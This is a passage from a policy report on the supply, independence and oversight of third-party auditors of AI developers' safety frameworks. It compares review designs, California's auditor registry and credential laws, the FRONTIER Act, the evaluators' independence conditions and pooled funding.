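| Reviewer | One of the four largest accounting firms | An accounting firm and an AI evaluation firm | An accounting firm and experts in several fields |
| Evidence | Organisation charts, board minutes, public documents | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also internal messages, logs and test results |
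| Criteria | The framework as written | A short list of specific checks | A detailed list of specific checks |
| Published | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the developer fails | No delay to its plans | Some actions wait until a few key areas comply | Some actions wait until more key areas comply |
| Timing | When the developer chooses | Yearly | Yearly |

Homewood and colleagues think leading developers could manage either of the first two versions in their first review. They rate accounting firms high for handling secrets and reviewing compliance, but low for AI expertise. Evaluation firms such as METR are strong on AI but had never done a compliance review, and the paper rates them medium for handling secrets. METR has since disclosed that attackers stole a key for using public AI models and separately probed its systems, though it believes they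 saw nothing sensitive.

The minimalist version uses no scarce AI experts, but it is the most likely to mislead. Readers would learn that a large accounting firm had reviewed the developer, but not that the firm had looked mainly at organisation charts and minutes, so an expectation gap would be likely. The more ambitious version is a much better place to start, provided the auditor also publishes the scope of the work.

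Specific checks matter because frameworks are often vague. A developer might promise to keep its safety argument accurate after releasing a model. Homewood and colleagues turn this promise into checks such as whether two named employees watch for problems and whether the team reviews the threats every quarter. An accountant can confirm that the quarterly review took place, but only an AI expert can judge whether the safety argument still holds.

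Some commitments are too loosely worded to break. Anthropic's framework said in 2025 that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions, and a company that never asked anyone would still comply. Homewood and colleagues suggest that reviewers list the commitments that need clearer wording. Early reviews would then be useful even if they couldn't reach a conclusion on every point, because the next auditor would have better criteria. An internal review beforehand would also keep outside experts from spending time on faults the company could have found itself.

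Learning and assurance conflict, however. According to the paper, employees and managers may be more open if the review is confidential. A secret review with no consequences might therefore teach the auditor and the developer the most, but it would give readers nothing to rely on. One compromise is to publish the scope and findings but withhold the names of the employees who helped.

### How laws and proposals would affect the shortage

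Governments and evaluators have several plans for AI auditors. Since most of these have barely begun, the effects in the table are estimates.

| Measure | Status in late November 2026 | Supply of auditors | Independence | Readers' trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration in California | Law, compulsory for covered audits from 2029 | Slightly lower | Basic conflict rules | May look like approval | Low |
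| State credential in California | Law, criteria due by May 2027 | Higher if it attracts clients | Reports on funding sources | Depends on the entry test | Falls if earlier audits count |
| Compulsory testing, licences and state assignment in California | Recommendations | Lower at first, with much more demand | Much stronger | Warranted if the standards are sound | High |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill | Higher if one licence covers the country | Depends on who pays | Easier to recognise | Could avoid duplication |
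| Evaluators' conditions | Voluntary | Lower among large firms | Stronger | Warranted if developers comply | Moderate |
| Pooled funding | Proposal | Higher | Stronger | Little direct effect | Shared |
| A body that checks auditors | Proposal | Lower at first | Stronger | More warranted | Moderate |

### California's registry and credential

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors in September, one of which, AB 1405, creates a registry for them. According to Mondaq, anyone who conducts a covered audit in the state must be registered from January 2029. A covered audit checks the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, so the rule might not apply to reviews of claims that a developer publishes voluntarily.

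A registered auditor can't have a financial or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and can't evaluate its own earlier work. It also can't assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company within the past 12 months. These rules affect a field in which people with the right expertise have probably crossed paths, as Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR. The one-year wait is a reasonable compromise. A researcher who left OpenAI could audit a rival immediately and their old work after a year.

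Registration requires little evidence of skill. Auditors submit a description of their services, their procedures and any certifications they have. They must then display their registration number on advertisements for covered audits. Readers may mistake the number for the state's approval of the auditor's work, much as they assume that someone has checked a published report.

The other law, SB 813, creates a higher tier of auditors, which the state will designate as independent verification organisations if they show that they can assess AI risks. The state must publish the criteria by 1 May 2027. Auditors can operate without this credential, so a demanding test would not reduce supply the way a compulsory licence would. The test would help readers only if they knew the difference between the two tiers.

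SB 813 also gives companies a reason to buy an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI model, an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. This protection is weaker than the partial protection in Fathom's original proposal, as it should be while nobody knows how good the auditors are. A court could give more weight to a thorough audit than to a superficial one. But some companies may not pay for an audit because they can't know how much it would help.

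Neither law makes developers hire an auditor. SB 53, an earlier California bill, included a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed it to address opposition, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. SB 813 reduces costs for companies that volunteer by letting them reuse suitable work from earlier audits, although someone has to check what that work left out.

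### California's recommendations of 18 November

A panel convened by Newsom now recommends that California go much further by setting safety standards for all AI companies and requiring independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). CalMatters reports that the state would license auditors and could revoke the licences of those that lacked independence or expertise.

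These are still only recommendations. Legislators can start proposing bills on 7 December 2026. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly on incident reporting and on the power to shut down dangerous systems, but he doesn't mention auditors in the pledge CalMatters quotes.

Common standards would answer the strongest argument for waiting, but the available auditors would have too much work. If the ten developers in the earlier example needed a separate review of each model at all three stages, demand would rise from 30 reviews a year to 90, while the five teams could still do only 15. Reviews of a single stage might be shorter, but probably not short enough for the teams to meet demand. The state would have to phase in the requirement or accept weaker auditors.

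Requiring a licence worsens the shortage of auditors at first, because every team that fails the test leaves more work for the others. An easier test would keep more teams, but passing it would be weaker evidence of competence. California could avoid some of this conflict by licensing auditors for particular tasks, so that a firm could check whether logs are complete without being qualified to judge a biological weapons test. The state could also let trainees work under a licensed team if that team signed the report.

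The panel also suggests that the state consider assigning auditors, so that developers no longer hire them. The Gujarat reform included random assignment, but there are so few AI auditors that California would also have to match them to tasks. If two of five teams have conflicts of interest and one lacks the right expertise, only two are left. Assignment could send experts to the most dangerous models instead of to the developers that asked first, though it wouldn't create more experts.

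The least convincing idea is to fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service, with a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors. At a rate of 10%, a developer that paid $2 million for an audit would owe another $200,000. The state would collect nothing from METR's reviews, because METR doesn't charge for them. The surcharge would make paid audits more expensive just as the state was trying to encourage more of them, and it would be highest for the most thorough ones. CalCompute might help auditors with their own computing, but a tax on developers' revenue or computing would raise money without adding to the price of a deeper audit.

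### Other states and Congress

Illinois plans annual audits from 2028. A fixed date gives auditors a reason to train people before the clients arrive, but this one doesn't leave much time. Experience with medical devices and defence contractors suggests that a deadline may slip if too few auditors or companies are ready.

A federal law could spare auditors from qualifying separately in every state. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. CNBC reports that independent verification organisations are a key part of the bill, and that Fathom helped draft it. OpenAI supports the verification provision and would prefer a federal requirement to state ones. The bill had not become law by October, and President Trump had signalled that he would leave the companies to regulate themselves.

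One national licence would be easier for readers to recognise and would save auditors paperwork, but any mistake in the entry test would affect the whole country. State rules let legislators compare approaches, but the comparison would take up time that the few qualified auditors could spend on audits.

### The evaluators' conditions

Developers could adopt stricter independence rules without waiting for a law. In the letter described earlier, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the AI Evaluator Forum asks them not to use embedded evaluators that they own or govern, or that have other significant business with them. Under its conditions, payment can't depend on the findings, and funding should continue even if the conclusions are unflattering. Evaluators should also be able to speak directly to the company's board and be protected from retaliatory lawsuits.

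Accenture's arrangement with Anthropic appears to fail the condition on other business. METR's comes closer to meeting it, although METR still depends on free access to models. Applying the condition strictly would favour small non-profits and exclude some firms with many staff. It could also rule out accounting firms that sell an AI developer's products, which would make GovAI's plan to pair accountants with evaluators harder to carry out.

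Dropping the independence condition altogether would be a mistake. A firm with a conflict of interest could still help the developer find faults while an independent team writes the public conclusion. Readers would need to know which firm did each job.

Many signatories work in evaluation and would gain from more demand for it, but several of their conditions would lose them business. The conditions would also take up more of developers' time, because evaluators who can see more documents and talk to more people will ask more questions. The letter allows time-limited redactions to protect security, privacy and intellectual property, so readers would still have to trust some conclusions without being able to check them.

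### A common fund and a check on the auditors

Strict independence rules are easier to meet if the money comes from a pooled fund of the kind Anthropic has endorsed. Suppose six developers supported ten teams at $15 million a year each. The total would be $150 million a year, or $25 million per developer, which is 0.05% of revenue for a company that brings in $50 billion a year.

A stable fund would let audit teams train people before they had work for them, which is harder to do with donations and one-off fees. But the teams would not be independent if developers could stop paying after a harsh report, so contributions would have to be fixed for several years. Someone other than the developers would also have to decide who received the money, because a fund controlled by the largest developers could favour auditors whose methods suit them.

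Someone would then have to check the auditors. California has the beginnings of a system for doing this. It can investigate registered auditors and remove them from the registry, and auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. Verification organisations will have to report each year on their methods and on any funding that affects their independence. But a state official can read all these records and still not discover that an auditor missed a serious fault.

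A stronger body would use back-checks and planted errors. Repeating a tenth of the work of ten teams would take the equivalent of one full team. That is a lot of staff to divert during a shortage, but it would give auditors the feedback they need to learn from practice. The body could start with checks that need little AI expertise, such as whether an auditor examined the logs it claimed to have sampled. It could postpone judging the hardest parts of a risk report until there were enough experts who had not worked on the original audit.
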